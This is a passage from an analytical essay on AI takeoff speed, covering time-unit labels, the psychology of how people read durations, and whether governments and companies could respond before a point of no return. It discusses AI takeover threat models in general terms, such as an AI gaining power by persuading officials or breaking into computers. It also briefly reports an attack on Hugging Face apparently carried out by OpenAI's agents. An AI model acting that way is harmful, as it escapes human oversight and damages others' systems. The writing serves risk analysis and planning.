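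Luuk simulated this process in domains where a test took either 1 or 100 units of time. Even a perfect chooser needed 9.4 units to finish in the fast domain and 902 in the slow one. The search was also more irregular in one domain than the other, but most of the gap comes from the length of the tests. Required approvals also slowed the process. In the digital domain, adding ten authorization steps cut the advantage of the b = 0.9 system over the b = 0.1 system from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold.

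The length of a test limits progress in this model because Luuk assumes that intelligence can't change it. A real superintelligence might run a thousand experiments at once, design experiments to answer several questions each, or replace some experiments with calculations. Still, people can't make cells divide or metal fatigue arbitrarily quickly by being clever, and AI probably can't either.

Luuk counts a takeoff lasting anything from minutes to a couple of weeks as fast, and one lasting months to years as slow. So even if the argument is entirely right, it only counts against takeoffs that last days or weeks and depend on physical experiments. It gives no reason to expect years rather than months, let alone decades. Luuk also accepts that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error.

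AI research is mostly digital, but it has its own bottlenecks, including long training runs and experiments that need a lot of computing power. Eth and Davidson think there may be ways around both. For example, AI could speed up training so that each generation arrives sooner than the last, although Ord expects this to reach a limit eventually. Lifland suggests that companies with vast amounts of AI labour could shift toward research that needs more thinking and fewer large experiments. Eth and Davidson also cite evidence that research effort improves algorithms quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If so, AI progress could keep accelerating without any additional chips.

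If software alone isn't enough, takeoff has to wait for hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish a software explosion from one in which AI also improves chip technology, and from a "full-stack" one in which AI also produces the chips. They expect the last two to start more gradually, but think they could eventually become very fast. A forecaster might expect several years of waiting for factories, then a few months of extremely rapid progress. That takeoff would take years in total, even if the most dangerous part took only months.

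People disagree about bottlenecks partly because they choose different endpoints for takeoff. The time it takes to test a drug matters if takeoff ends when AI has transformed medicine, but not if it ends when AI is vastly better than people at AI research. People who agree on the endpoint can still disagree about software bottlenecks. Nobody has yet seen AI do all of the research needed to build its successor, so nobody knows how short the time between generations can get.

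### Saying it with a spread

The simplest way to express uncertainty is to name the unit of the median and add a range. Davidson's forecast would then read "years-long, most likely between four months and twenty years, with a median of three years". The range covers the middle 80% of his probability, and its upper end is about sixty times its lower end. "Years-long" alone would hide how uncertain he was.

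A median is misleading when a forecast has two peaks. A hypothetical forecaster, Clara, thinks the duration of takeoff depends on whether AI can improve itself without new hardware. She expects takeoff to last a few months if it can and decades if it can't. She gives 45% to months, 10% to years and 45% to decades. Her median falls in the years range, the outcome she considers least likely.

Forecasts like Clara's occur in milder form. The AI Futures Project calls its December 2025 model less "binary" than its predecessor, which gave more probability to both very fast and very slow takeoffs. The new model includes growth in computing power, so when self-improvement isn't enough by itself, more chips can still lead to superintelligence.

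Clara would do better to give a probability for each unit: "45% months, 10% years, 45% decades". This is hardly longer than a median with a range, and it shows both peaks. She has to state where each unit begins so that readers can compare her forecast with others, since moving one boundary changed Davidson's share for the shorter units by about 15 points. She also needs a category for "never" if she thinks AI might stall before superintelligence. Davidson didn't need one because he assumed AGI would arrive by 2100.

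Forecasting sites can collect even more detail. Metaculus has a question about how many months will pass between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, and forecasters answer it with a probability curve over the possible durations. Readers can convert the curve into a probability for each unit, such as months or years, but they then lose the information about how the probability is spread within each unit.

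Few people will recite three percentages in conversation. They can instead say "probably years, but quite possibly months", which conveys most of the information in Davidson's 55% and 25%. How listeners interpret words like "probably" is a separate problem.

Some forecasters also need to say what their odds depend on. In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoffs that start earlier tend to be faster. Doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the old model in 17% of all simulations, and in about 35% of those in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027. Someone who accepts this could say "months-long if it starts by 2030, years-long if it starts later". Kokotajlo isn't sure the correlation is right and partly suspects the reverse. If AGI takes decades to arrive, the world will have built an enormous stock of chips, and the first systems able to improve themselves could use all of it at once.

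## What people infer from a time unit

A forecaster can choose a label carefully and still mislead people, because they may infer more than the label means. Claims about how people interpret takeoff labels rest mostly on anecdote and argument. Psychologists have run experiments on time units, but these were about car repairs, weddings and pensions rather than AI.

### Arnold's prediction and the bet nobody made

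In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Arnold predicted that policymakers would hear "slow" as "later". He expected this to waste their time at the very least, and thought it quite likely that many of them would base plans on the mistake. He offered to bet that the term would have significant real-world consequences, if someone could work out the details of the bet.

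One commenter was willing to take the other side of the bet, depending on those terms, and would certainly have bet against Joe Biden or the next president saying "slow takeoff" in a speech about AI. Someone replied that the relevant question was whether a policy adviser would misinform the president or another major decision-maker. The adviser might have misunderstood a report that used the term, or might have read a report whose author had relied on another report by someone who was confused. The person replying thought the second route very likely. The commenter refused to bet on that because they didn't consider it "real world impact". They would count an official report signed by the president's office, or something with the force of law, such as an executive order.

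Neither version would have made a good bet. Confusion that passes through three people leaves hardly any trace, so nobody could show whether it had happened. An executive order is easy to check, but a misunderstanding could waste months of a government department's time without ever appearing in one. A workable bet might have been on how many published government documents that mention takeoff treat "slow" as meaning that AGI is further off, with a judge deciding each case.

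Whether people hear "slow" as "later" may also depend on the question they have in mind. One commenter thought conversations about AI timelines almost always start with "how soon?", which makes it easy to hear "fast" as "soon". Another thought takeoff speed was more like taking an ice cream cake to a party, where a short journey matters more than an early arrival. Even so, that commenter ended up more inclined to think the terminology was bad.

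### "Slow" and "fast" in a law journal

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They introduce slow and fast takeoff as the two scenarios in the literature, but take the definitions from a *New Yorker* article. AI goes from below human intelligence to far above it over years in a slow takeoff, and over months or even minutes in a fast one.

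This is a real example of the kind of chain that came up in the argument about the bet. The words went from AI researchers to a magazine, then to law professors who want governments to act. It doesn't support Arnold's specific fear, since these definitions don't suggest that a slow takeoff starts later. But along the way, the definitions lost Christiano's economic doublings and any mention of smoothness.

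"Fast" now covers both eleven minutes and eleven months, which is about 44,000 times as long. Druzin and colleagues warn that unless people solve the problem of controlling AI in advance, a fast takeoff would leave very little time to solve it. This is obviously true if takeoff lasts eleven minutes, but much less so if it lasts eleven months. The sentence they quoted already gave time units, which would have been more useful to a lawyer than the word "fast".

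The same article describes climate change as a "slow-moving" risk that allows some trial and error. A reader who applies this sense of "slow" to takeoff will conclude that a slow takeoff gives people second chances, which is a much stronger claim than saying that the takeoff lasts for years.

### Words that sound sensible

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Arnold's post, remembers meeting many people who dismissed Yudkowsky's view as silly science fiction and recommended Christiano's "continuous slow takeoff" as "much more sensible". He would point out that Christiano's slow takeoff was supposed to be like the industrial revolution, only a hundred times faster. If the industrial revolution lasted about 150 years, such a takeoff would last a year and a half. He thinks these people preferred Christiano's view because it sounded respectable and close to the status quo.

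A reply disputed the figure and suggested that Christiano had expected more like five to ten years. That would still be 15 to 30 times as fast as the industrial revolution, and the reply added that the change would be far more extreme, since people might end up with a billion times as much energy. So the anecdote still holds with the corrected figure. But it is weak evidence about the word "slow", because it is one person's memory of conversations from years earlier, and the people in it may have been persuaded by Christiano's arguments. They had also heard "continuous", which sounds just as moderate.

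The replacements that Arnold favoured could mislead people in the same direction. One commenter objected that "smooth" and "soft" still sound like "slow", as if there will be time to react. Whoever added "exponential/explosive" to Arnold's poll was similarly concerned that words like "smooth" might have positive connotations. Another commenter thought that "smooth" and "gradual" now remind people of chatbots that get a little better with each release. People who make that connection may expect the economy to change steadily too. The commenter thought recent progress suggested otherwise, because companies were improving their models faster than anyone could put them to use.

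In all of these arguments, people who already knew the subject well say what listeners would probably think. None of the arguments shows how often listeners actually think it.

Even if such misunderstandings are common, better words might not settle many disputes. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI into conclusions and premises. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, compared with 9% of their factual claims, so they could easily have misunderstood each other. But optimists and pessimists disagreed about existential risk mainly because they had different forecasts and different beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about how fast AI capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures.

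This counts against Arnold's complaint about wasted arguments on LessWrong, although podcast guests may argue differently from forum users. The method could also miss some of the confusion. If one guest says takeoff will be slow and another says it will be fast, the software may well record a disagreement about forecasts, even if both expect it to take three years.

### Finer units sound more precise

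The best evidence on what a time unit conveys comes from consumer research. In *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, Zhang and Schwarz (2012) gave 90 marketing students an announcement that a construction project would take "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks", depending on the version. The students circled the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar.

| Wording | Average time between earliest and latest dates |
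|---|---|
| 1 year | 140 days |
| 12 months | 105 days |
| 52 weeks | 84 days |

The three phrases mean practically the same thing, but the window for "1 year" was two thirds wider than the window for "52 weeks". The researchers found a smaller effect when they asked 267 people on a university campus about a car repair, with a window of 24.8 days for "1 month" and 20.6 days for "30 days".

Zhang and Schwarz explain this with the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much detail as is useful, but no more than the speaker can justify. Someone who says "52 weeks" when "a year" would do presumably has a reason for being so exact.

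If that explanation is right, the effect should disappear when listeners doubt that the speaker knows. In a second study, 128 people read that a carmaker would launch a new type of car in "2 years" or in "104 weeks", then estimated how long any delay would be. When the news came from the company's chief research officer, they expected a delay of 17.6 months after "2 years" but only 9.6 months after "104 weeks". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the figures were 17.4 and 13.8 months, a difference that could easily have been chance. The evidence that the source changed the effect of the unit was borderline for this question, but it was stronger in a third study, in which 65 people read about a power company that was either trustworthy or known for falsifying its accounts.

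A coarse unit leaves people room to rely on their experience of how long things usually take. After an accident, the power company promised to restore electricity within "4 days" or within "96 hours". When the company was trustworthy, people who read "4 days" saw a 43% chance that the power would be back at least a day early, compared with 17% for people who read "96 hours". Power cuts usually end sooner than four days, so experience favoured an early repair. In the first study, people stretched their windows mostly towards later dates because construction projects usually run late.

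If these results apply to takeoff, "300 days" will sound more exact than "10 months" and make people more confident that takeoff will last about that long. "Months-long" should suggest the widest range of durations, though Zhang and Schwarz never tested a unit without a number. That suits a forecaster as uncertain as Davidson. But listeners will interpret "months" according to their own expectations, leaning towards the long end if they think technology always arrives late and towards the short end if they have watched AI repeatedly beat forecasts.

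A false impression of precision could also affect plans. In their last study, Zhang and Schwarz asked 84 people to choose a GPS device to rent for a difficult hike of an hour and a half. When battery life was given in minutes, 57% chose the cheaper device, which lasted "up to 120 minutes". When it was given in hours, only 26% chose the cheaper device, now described as lasting "up to 2 hours", and the rest paid more for one that lasted up to three. An official who reads "300 days" might similarly leave a smaller safety margin than one who reads "10 months".

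The analogy is weakest on trust, because a carmaker's research chief has launched cars before, while nobody has been through an AI takeoff. For readers who see AI forecasters as similar to the fan website, it shouldn't matter whether the forecast is in days or months.

### Units and when people start to act

*When Does the Future Begin?* (Lewis and Oyserman, 2015) studied whether the unit of time affects how soon people prepare for something. In three online studies with 386 people in total, participants said when they should start saving for a newborn child's college education or for their own retirement. Some imagined the wait in years and others in days. College was 18 years or 6,570 days away, and retirement was 30 or 40 years away or the same time in days. Those who thought in days planned to start saving four times sooner.

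The effect was moderate (a standardised difference of 0.44), and part of it may come from the answer form. The "years" group completed "In ____ years", and the "days" group completed "In ____ days". A parent who wants to start saving next month can write "30" on the days form but has to choose between "0", "1" and an awkward fraction on the years form. Participants also only said what they would do, and the unit had no effect on how much they planned to save.

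A fourth study, with 400 people, found that the unit made no difference to how far away or how important college and retirement felt. Lewis and Oyserman propose instead that counting in days makes people feel more connected to the person they will become. Their evidence, from a study of 316 people, is thin. Each link in the proposed explanation is weak, and the unit had almost no correlation with how much people preferred money now to money later. According to the note under the published correlations, a higher value means years. That would mean people felt slightly more connected when they thought in years, which contradicts the proposal, but the note is probably wrong.

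Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of these studies, or of Zhang and Schwarz's, but a related finding has since failed to replicate. FORRT's *To Know and to Care*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, covers a 2015 study in which feeling connected to one's future self affected how people responded to reminders of what else their money could buy. Two researchers repeated the study in 2026 with new data. The reminders still made people less willing to buy, but the connection to the future self made no difference. The repeat didn't test Lewis and Oyserman's result, but it is a reason to be more doubtful about their explanation.

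If the result carries over, people who hear that superintelligence will come "300 days after AGI" will probably plan to start work sooner than people who hear "10 months". But Lewis and Oyserman used units to measure the wait until an event, while a unit label measures how long the takeoff lasts. "AGI in 1,500 days" would be closer to their college fund example than "a 300-day takeoff" is.

Two of their other studies may be more relevant to unit labels, and they are less encouraging. The participants, 82 adults online and 80 students, read about someone already preparing for an event and guessed when it would take place. On average, adults answering in days thought a friend's birthday party was 5 days away, while those answering in months thought it was 32 days away. For a wedding, the averages were 9 months for people answering in months and 18 months for people answering in years. Rounding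 must explain a good deal of this too, since the shortest nonzero answer in whole months is one month. Lewis and Oyserman's explanation is that people treat the unit as a hint about the date.

AI takeoff resembles these cases because companies are already working towards it and nobody knows when it will start. A listener who hears "days-long takeoff" might therefore guess that it will start soon, and "decades-long takeoff" can sound far off. In the experiment, though, the unit was part of the question people had to answer, whereas a listener who hears "days-long takeoff" can take the unit to describe the takeoff itself instead of the time before it starts.

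### Whether people notice the number or the unit

"300 days" and "10 months" are about the same length, but which sounds longer depends on whether people pay more attention to the number or the unit. Earlier research had found that people usually go by the number, so an increase in delivery time from 7 to 21 days seems larger than one from 1 to 3 weeks. Monga and Bagchi (2012), in *Years, Months, and Days versus 1, 12, and 365*, showed that this effect can reverse. When people are thinking abstractly, or when the unit stands out more than the number, a change given in weeks seems larger than the same change given in days. They found the same pattern with the heights of buildings and the weights of nutrients.

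If Monga and Bagchi's results apply here, an engineer planning next year's safety tests would find "300 days" longer than "10 months", while someone reflecting on the future of humanity would find it shorter. "Months-long" has no number, so both should judge mainly by the unit. The change from "weeks-long" to "months-long" would then seem large even if the underlying forecasts were seven weeks and nine weeks. However, Monga and Bagchi studied changes in a quantity, so their results fit a revised forecast better than a single one.

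The unit may also affect how close and how probable an event feels. *The Power of Numbers* (2013), by the survey firm Corona Insights, describes a conference talk in which Andrew White and Virginia Kwan suggested that "1 week" feels more distant and less probable than "7 days". If so, a 300-day takeoff should feel closer and more probable than a ten-month one. A conference talk is weak evidence, and Lewis and Oyserman found no such difference in felt distance, though they asked about events decades away.

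Some units sound odd for the length of time they describe. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, people rated a product with a 731-day warranty worse than one with a 2-year warranty, mainly when they saw it by itself. When they compared it with warranties of 550 and 365 days, they focused on the differences between the numbers. "A takeoff of 300 days" might likewise sound strange in a headline but normal in a table of forecasts.

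Forecasters can also give dates instead of units. A study with seven experiments and 50,916 whiskey auctions, summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, found that an interval feels longer when it is stated as a length of time than as a calendar year. For example, "in the next four years" seems longer than "by 2030". Unit labels always give a length, so "a three-year takeoff" may feel longer than "a takeoff from 2032 to 2035". Forecasters who want to convey urgency should probably add dates, if they are willing to commit to any.

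### Putting a number next to the word

The most relevant research on vague words in official reports is about probability. The UN's climate panel uses a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked members of the public what probability sentences containing these terms expressed. People tended to choose figures too close to 50%, and their answers varied widely. Their answers were closer to the panel's definitions when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term.

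If readers treat "slow takeoff" the way they treated the climate panel's "very likely", a glossary at the back of a report won't do much to stop them from giving the term their own meaning. It would be better to write "a slow takeoff (two to five years)" every time. The same applies to "months-long", which some readers will take to mean two or three months and others anything under two years. The analogy is limited because the climate panel had agreed on what "very likely" meant, whereas takeoff forecasters have never agreed on a definition of "slow".

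### A test of takeoff labels

There seems to be no published experiment on how people understand takeoff labels, but one wouldn't be hard to run. Participants would read a short briefing on AGI and superintelligence that is identical except for the single phrase describing the expected takeoff. One set of phrases would be "slow", "smooth", "years-long" and "three-year", and the other would be "fast", "sharp", "months-long", "ten-month" and "300-day".

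Everyone would then answer the same questions:

- When will takeoff start?
- What are the earliest and latest dates on which it could end?
- Which of these three curves shows how AI will improve during it?
- By what date should the government have emergency rules ready?

Participants would mark dates on the same calendar, so that differences in the response form couldn't lead some of them to give larger numbers, as may have happened in Lewis and Oyserman's studies. Half of the briefings would say that takeoff starts in 2032. In a separate split, half would come from a well-known research institute and half from an anonymous forum post, to test whether the precision people infer depends on trust here too.

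Arnold's prediction is right if people who read "slow" expect takeoff to start later than people who read "years-long" do. If both groups expect an equally late start, the idea of a long takeoff itself makes people think it is far off, and changing the word won't help. A commenter on Arnold's post suspected something like this, and worried that people were confusing the concepts themselves and not just their names. If readers of "months-long" expect an earlier start than readers of "years-long", then time units also lead people to infer a start date from a duration, which is the problem they were meant to fix.

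The sample would have to be larger than in most of the studies above. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as Lewis and Oyserman's 0.44, a researcher needs about 80 people per phrase. An effect of 0.2, which would still matter if thousands of officials read the same report, takes about 400 per phrase, or 3,600 people for all nine. It is feasible to recruit that many members of the public, but not that many policymakers, the group Arnold's claim was about. The researcher could use a second sample of 160 legislative staff to compare only "slow" with "years-long", without telling them a start date.

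## Whether a time unit tells us if people could respond in time

In 2014, Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration and described what people could do in each. In a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, he thought political institutions would have an excellent chance to adapt. People could try one approach after another, train new experts, and negotiate enforceable treaties. He expected most earlier preparations to become obsolete as better solutions became apparent during the takeoff.

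In a takeoff of months or years, people would have some chance to respond, but little time to analyse the situation or solve difficult coordination problems. They couldn't build new political or security systems, but they could use the ones they had. If takeoff took minutes, hours or days, people might not notice anything unusual until they had lost, and their fate would depend on earlier preparations. At most they could take some simple step planned in advance, much as a president can open the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike.

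*The Intelligence Explosion*, a blog post that summarises Bostrom's categories, is more pessimistic about the middle of the range. It says two years isn't enough to write safety regulations, let alone implement them.

All these claims rest on a comparison. People can respond if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out < time until the point of no return

Both sides are measured from the start of takeoff. The point of no return is Kokotajlo's term for when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks. A unit label gives the length of takeoff, not any of these four quantities. That length equals the right-hand side only if the point of no return comes exactly at the end of takeoff.

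### Noticing

In the thread that produced the unit labels, someone joked that a days-long takeoff would leave plenty of time for missiles to destroy a company's data centres. The serious answer was that this is true "only if you know the takeoff is happening".

The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the question of whether improvement beyond human level will be "observable in time to respond" as part of the dispute about takeoff speed. People who expect a gradual takeoff think everyone will see the effects of each advance before the next big one. In a rapid takeoff inside a company's laboratory, outsiders might see little until the company released something.

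The best evidence of such a loop would be a company's records, such as its productivity figures and its logs of who or what changed the code, but companies keep these private. According to the RAND researchers, the public learns mostly from researchers at the leading laboratories, who have incentives to emphasise how much AI contributes. One forum commenter with industry experience guessed that public reports often lag several months behind the work, so a takeoff lasting months could end before the public realised it had begun.

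Official assessments add their own delay. If a government assesses AI once a year, a six-month takeoff that starts on a random date has a 50% chance of falling entirely between two assessments. With monthly assessments, at least five would take place during the takeoff. The RAND researchers consider annual assessments too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and want monitoring closer to what financial traders do, with many indicators updated in real time.

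The researchers also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would force a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself, or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Such triggers help officials notice a change sooner and also decide sooner, because they have already argued about what the event would mean. But only the AI companies can measure the share of research that AI does, and a company that publishes the figure alone may help its competitors or attract regulators. The researchers therefore think companies may have to commit to reporting it together, or governments may have to arrange joint reporting.

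### How long recent responses took

Laws and incidents give some idea of the other delays. The incidents below were not takeoffs, and the table covers only when they happened and how people responded.

| Response | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act becomes law | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | In force, 1 August 2024 | 39 months |
| EU AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 August 2026 | 63 months |
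| EU AI Act, first duties for high-risk systems | Proposal, 21 April 2021 | 2 December 2027 | 79 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature, July 2026 | Audits, from 2028 | At least 17 months |
| Attack on Hugging Face, attribution | Attack begins, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, 20 July | 9 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, training pause | Attack begins, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI announces the pause, 18 August | 38 days |
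| Medicare portal access in Australia | Access, 18 June 2026 | Report to the Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |

The European law supports the blog's pessimism about two years, since negotiators needed more than three just to pass it. Speed also affects what a law has to cover. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out 19 months later, so lawmakers had to add them during the negotiations. Carrying out the law has also taken longer than planned. An amending law moved the first duties for high-risk systems back 16 months from August 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

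Companies can act faster. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). The 38 days in the table are an upper limit, because a company can pause before announcing it.

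A later pause may have followed its trigger even more quickly. The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had stopped a training run after an incident on the 20th, and that by the 25th it had said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with any evaluation or use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to incidents from the summer, which would make the response much slower than five days. Neither report gives an end date for the pause, and OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

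A company can stop its own training without a vote, a treaty or a new agency, but it can also restart on its own authority. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that the company resumed its largest planned run on 28 August after putting it on hold.

The Medicare dates show the delay before a government can begin to decide. They don't show how much of the 84 days passed before anyone noticed the access and how much passed between noticing it and telling the government, but the government couldn't begin to decide during either period.

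These examples come from ordinary politics, and legislators move faster in an emergency. In March 2020, the US Congress passed a relief package of about $2 trillion, which became law 16 days after the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic. But much of the money went out through existing tax and unemployment offices, and no government has an existing office for managing an AI takeoff. The relief package fits Bostrom's claim that people can apply old systems faster than they can build new ones.

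### Six months and five years

The comparison is easiest to work through with three responses modelled on the table:

- A company pauses its training, which takes one month from noticing the problem.
- A state passes an audit law and the audits begin, which takes 24 months (six to write and pass the law, an assumption, and 18 to prepare the audits).
- A large group of countries passes a law and begins to enforce it, which takes 63 months.

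If the point of no return comes at the very end of takeoff, the time left to respond depends only on when people notice the takeoff.

| Noticed after | Time left in a six-month takeoff | Time left in a five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 3 months | 3 months | 57 months |
| 5½ months | 2 weeks | 54½ months |
| 12 months | None | 48 months |
| 36 months | None | 24 months |
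| 54 months | None | 6 months |

In the six-month takeoff, the company can pause in time if people notice within five months. Neither law could be enforced in time, even if everyone noticed on the first day. For the larger law to be enforced by the end of the takeoff, someone would have to propose it 57 months before the takeoff began.

In the five-year takeoff, the state can start its audits in time if it notices the takeoff within three years. The larger law would come three months too late even if the state noticed at the start. If people take four and a half years to notice, they have six months left to respond, the same as people who notice a six-month takeoff immediately.

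The shape of takeoff can cause such a long delay even if no one is careless. Suppose a government notices takeoff when AI is ten times as able as it was at the start. The report's first table has three five-year paths, all of which would be called "years-long". AI reaches the tenfold mark after 16 days if ability grows evenly, after 20 months if it grows exponentially, and after four and a half years on the path with r = 2. The state's audit law is in time on the first two paths and far too late on the third.

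The label is more informative at the extremes. If takeoff lasts ten days, finding out whose system is responsible could take nine days, and no legislature will have time to pass a new law. If it lasts thirty years, people have time for every response in the table several times over, provided the point of no return doesn't come early. For takeoffs of months or years, which include most of the central estimates, whether people can respond in time depends on how long they take to notice and what they are trying to do.

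### When the point of no return is not at the end

If people lose control 80% of the way through, they have less than five months in the six-month takeoff and four years in the five-year one. The state in the five-year takeoff then has to notice within two years instead of three.

But people may also have time left after takeoff. An AI system that becomes superintelligent in a week still has to use its intelligence before it can disempower anyone, and if that requires new physical technology, Luuk's argument about slow experiments applies. In one pair of simulations, Luuk made a task harder by raising the share of useless hypotheses to 75%. The superintelligent agent then needed 13 steps instead of 12, and its lead over an ordinary agent grew to 7.5-fold only because the ordinary agent wasted more time.

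An AI could therefore have a large lead over people and still not finish quickly. If each of the 13 steps required a two-week laboratory experiment, the work would take six months, however short the takeoff had been. Each order for equipment and each request for permission would also give somebody a chance to notice. Luuk thinks people who expect a fast takeoff face a dilemma, because they need the world to be uncertain enough that great intelligence is a decisive advantage, but the same uncertainty forces the AI to run tests that take time.

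The need for laboratory experiments would do little to slow down an AI that can gain power without new physical technology. Persuading officials or breaking into computers takes few such experiments, and people would have the least warning of an AI that used these routes. A forecast of "days" doesn't specify which route the AI would take, so people can't infer from it whether they would have days or months to respond.

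### How much work people can do in the time

Calendar time matters mainly because people can use it. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain why a longer takeoff would produce much more safety work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or more.

Safety researchers today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work may turn out to be useless. In a slow takeoff, they could study systems much closer to the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would also spread, and if society came to take AI at least as seriously as climate change, the total amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds.

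Cotton-Barratt and Ord admit that some work has to happen in sequence, so a crowd of researchers can't always replace years of patient research, but they think the number of researchers would outweigh this. That seems right for finding bugs in software, but less so for laws and institutions. If an auditor has to watch a company for six months before judging it, adding more auditors won't shorten the six months.

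They conclude that people who can influence how AI develops should try to make takeoff slow, because that would be safer. But they think technical safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, because less work will get done in those and each additional piece matters more.

An invented example shows how strong the second argument can be. Suppose people will do 10 units of safety work if takeoff is fast and 1,000 if it is slow, and that every doubling of the total reduces the danger by the same amount. An extra unit done today then reduces the danger about 95 times as much in the fast case as in the slow one. If each piece of work helps in only one of the two cases, even someone who thinks a fast takeoff is only 10% likely should expect about ten times as much benefit from work aimed at the fast case as from work aimed at the slow one.

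A researcher can reasonably plan for a takeoff that lasts weeks while forecasting one that lasts years. In that case, anyone who infers the forecast from the researcher's work will get the wrong unit.

Choosing the slower path can also have drawbacks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would be harder to understand and control than AI with a clear internal design, which is a good reason to avoid it. But because it is so opaque, it might also be worse at improving itself, which might slow takeoff, and they think this could be a reason to prefer it. The comparison of response times can't settle the matter, because neuromorphic AI might increase the time available but would also increase the work needed.

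A long takeoff isn't always better either. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017), Gopal Sarma grants that a slower transition may give people chances to intervene if the first systems have serious design flaws. But if the systems are correctly designed, Sarma prefers a takeoff of minutes, hours or days, because a superintelligence would carry out the resulting changes with more precision and thought than people could. This position is consistent but of limited use to anyone choosing between a fast and a slow takeoff, because they would need to know that the design was correct before giving up the chance to fix it.

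### Whether AI could speed up the response

AI may also speed up people's response, as *Redefining Fast Takeoff* argues. Koçak and colleagues reconstruct a version of this argument from Yann LeCun's podcast interview. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and these would block manipulation the way a filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly through the industry, so nobody keeps a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that people can recover from an ordinary computer attack but get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

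LeCun's argument depends on the defenders' AI being about as good as the attackers'. If one laboratory is six months ahead and takeoff lasts three months, its AI will complete takeoff before the defenders' AI begins. In a takeoff of many years, a six-month lead matters much less, so the argument is stronger for longer units.

Even very good AI would only partly shorten the time needed to put a new law into effect. Suppose that 4 of the 24 months for the state's audit law go into research and drafting, and 20 into negotiations, votes, hiring auditors and giving companies time to comply. If AI does the research and drafting a hundred times as fast, that part takes little more than a day, but the whole process still takes about 20 months. People could shorten the remaining time by giving up hearings or handing decisions to AI, but they would then be relying on AI systems when they were least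 sure they could trust them.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers which problems people can leave for more capable AI to solve. In the scenario it describes, AI research compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. This brings new weapons, new ways to entrench a dictatorship, and claims to resources in space, and people face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. At ten times the usual pace, the 63 months that the EU needed would contain as much technological change as 52 ordinary years, as if a law about computers were proposed in 1970 and enforced in 2022.

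Well-behaved superintelligence could help with some of these problems, but not with decisions that people have to make before it exists. Forethought therefore recommends designing institutions early for new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings. It also wants more people to understand the problems beforehand, so that they need less time to catch up and decide, even if takeoff is no slower.

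### How people could waste a long takeoff

People can have enough time and still fail to use it. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) argues that even a soft takeoff might take only ten or twenty years, which is short for something that affects so many parts of society. This is its reply to the argument that society will adapt because changes on this scale take time. The survey also quotes the hope that AI will fail in small ways before it fails catastrophically, and that people will "presumably" learn from the small failures instead of patching the system and releasing it again.

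A longer takeoff gives institutions more time to adapt, but also more time to stop paying attention. With each year that passes without a disaster, people have more reason to think the warnings were exaggerated, and their businesses and public services become more dependent on AI. By the time a serious problem appears, switching the systems off may be too expensive for anyone to propose. This could happen in a five-year takeoff, but it is more likely in a thirty-year one because people have longer to get used to AI.

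Competition is a different problem, because people can see what is happening and still be unable to stop. The post *Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs* responds to the view that a moderate takeoff leaves "time to figure out what to do". In the most optimistic scenario its author can imagine if alignment (getting AI to want what people want) isn't fully solved, human-level AI takes several decades to play out. People who don't turn themselves into software still lose to those who do, and human beings as we know them are gone within a few centuries at most.

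*nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues that beings that think and act vastly faster than people might find people as slow as plants, and would need strong and lasting goodwill not to take people's land and resources. The post concludes that people need to solve some difficult alignment problems early in takeoff, even if everything else goes well. Its author isn't very confident in the argument but hasn't yet heard a convincing reply.

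If this is right, the point of no return could come near the beginning of a decades-long takeoff, when people set the goals of systems that later outcompete them. A forty-year takeoff might then leave people three years to act. The argument depends on people being unable to correct those goals later with help from other AI, and LeCun would dispute that. But it shows how a takeoff could last decades and still be unsafe, contrary to what Bostrom's categories suggest.

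### What people do with the forecast

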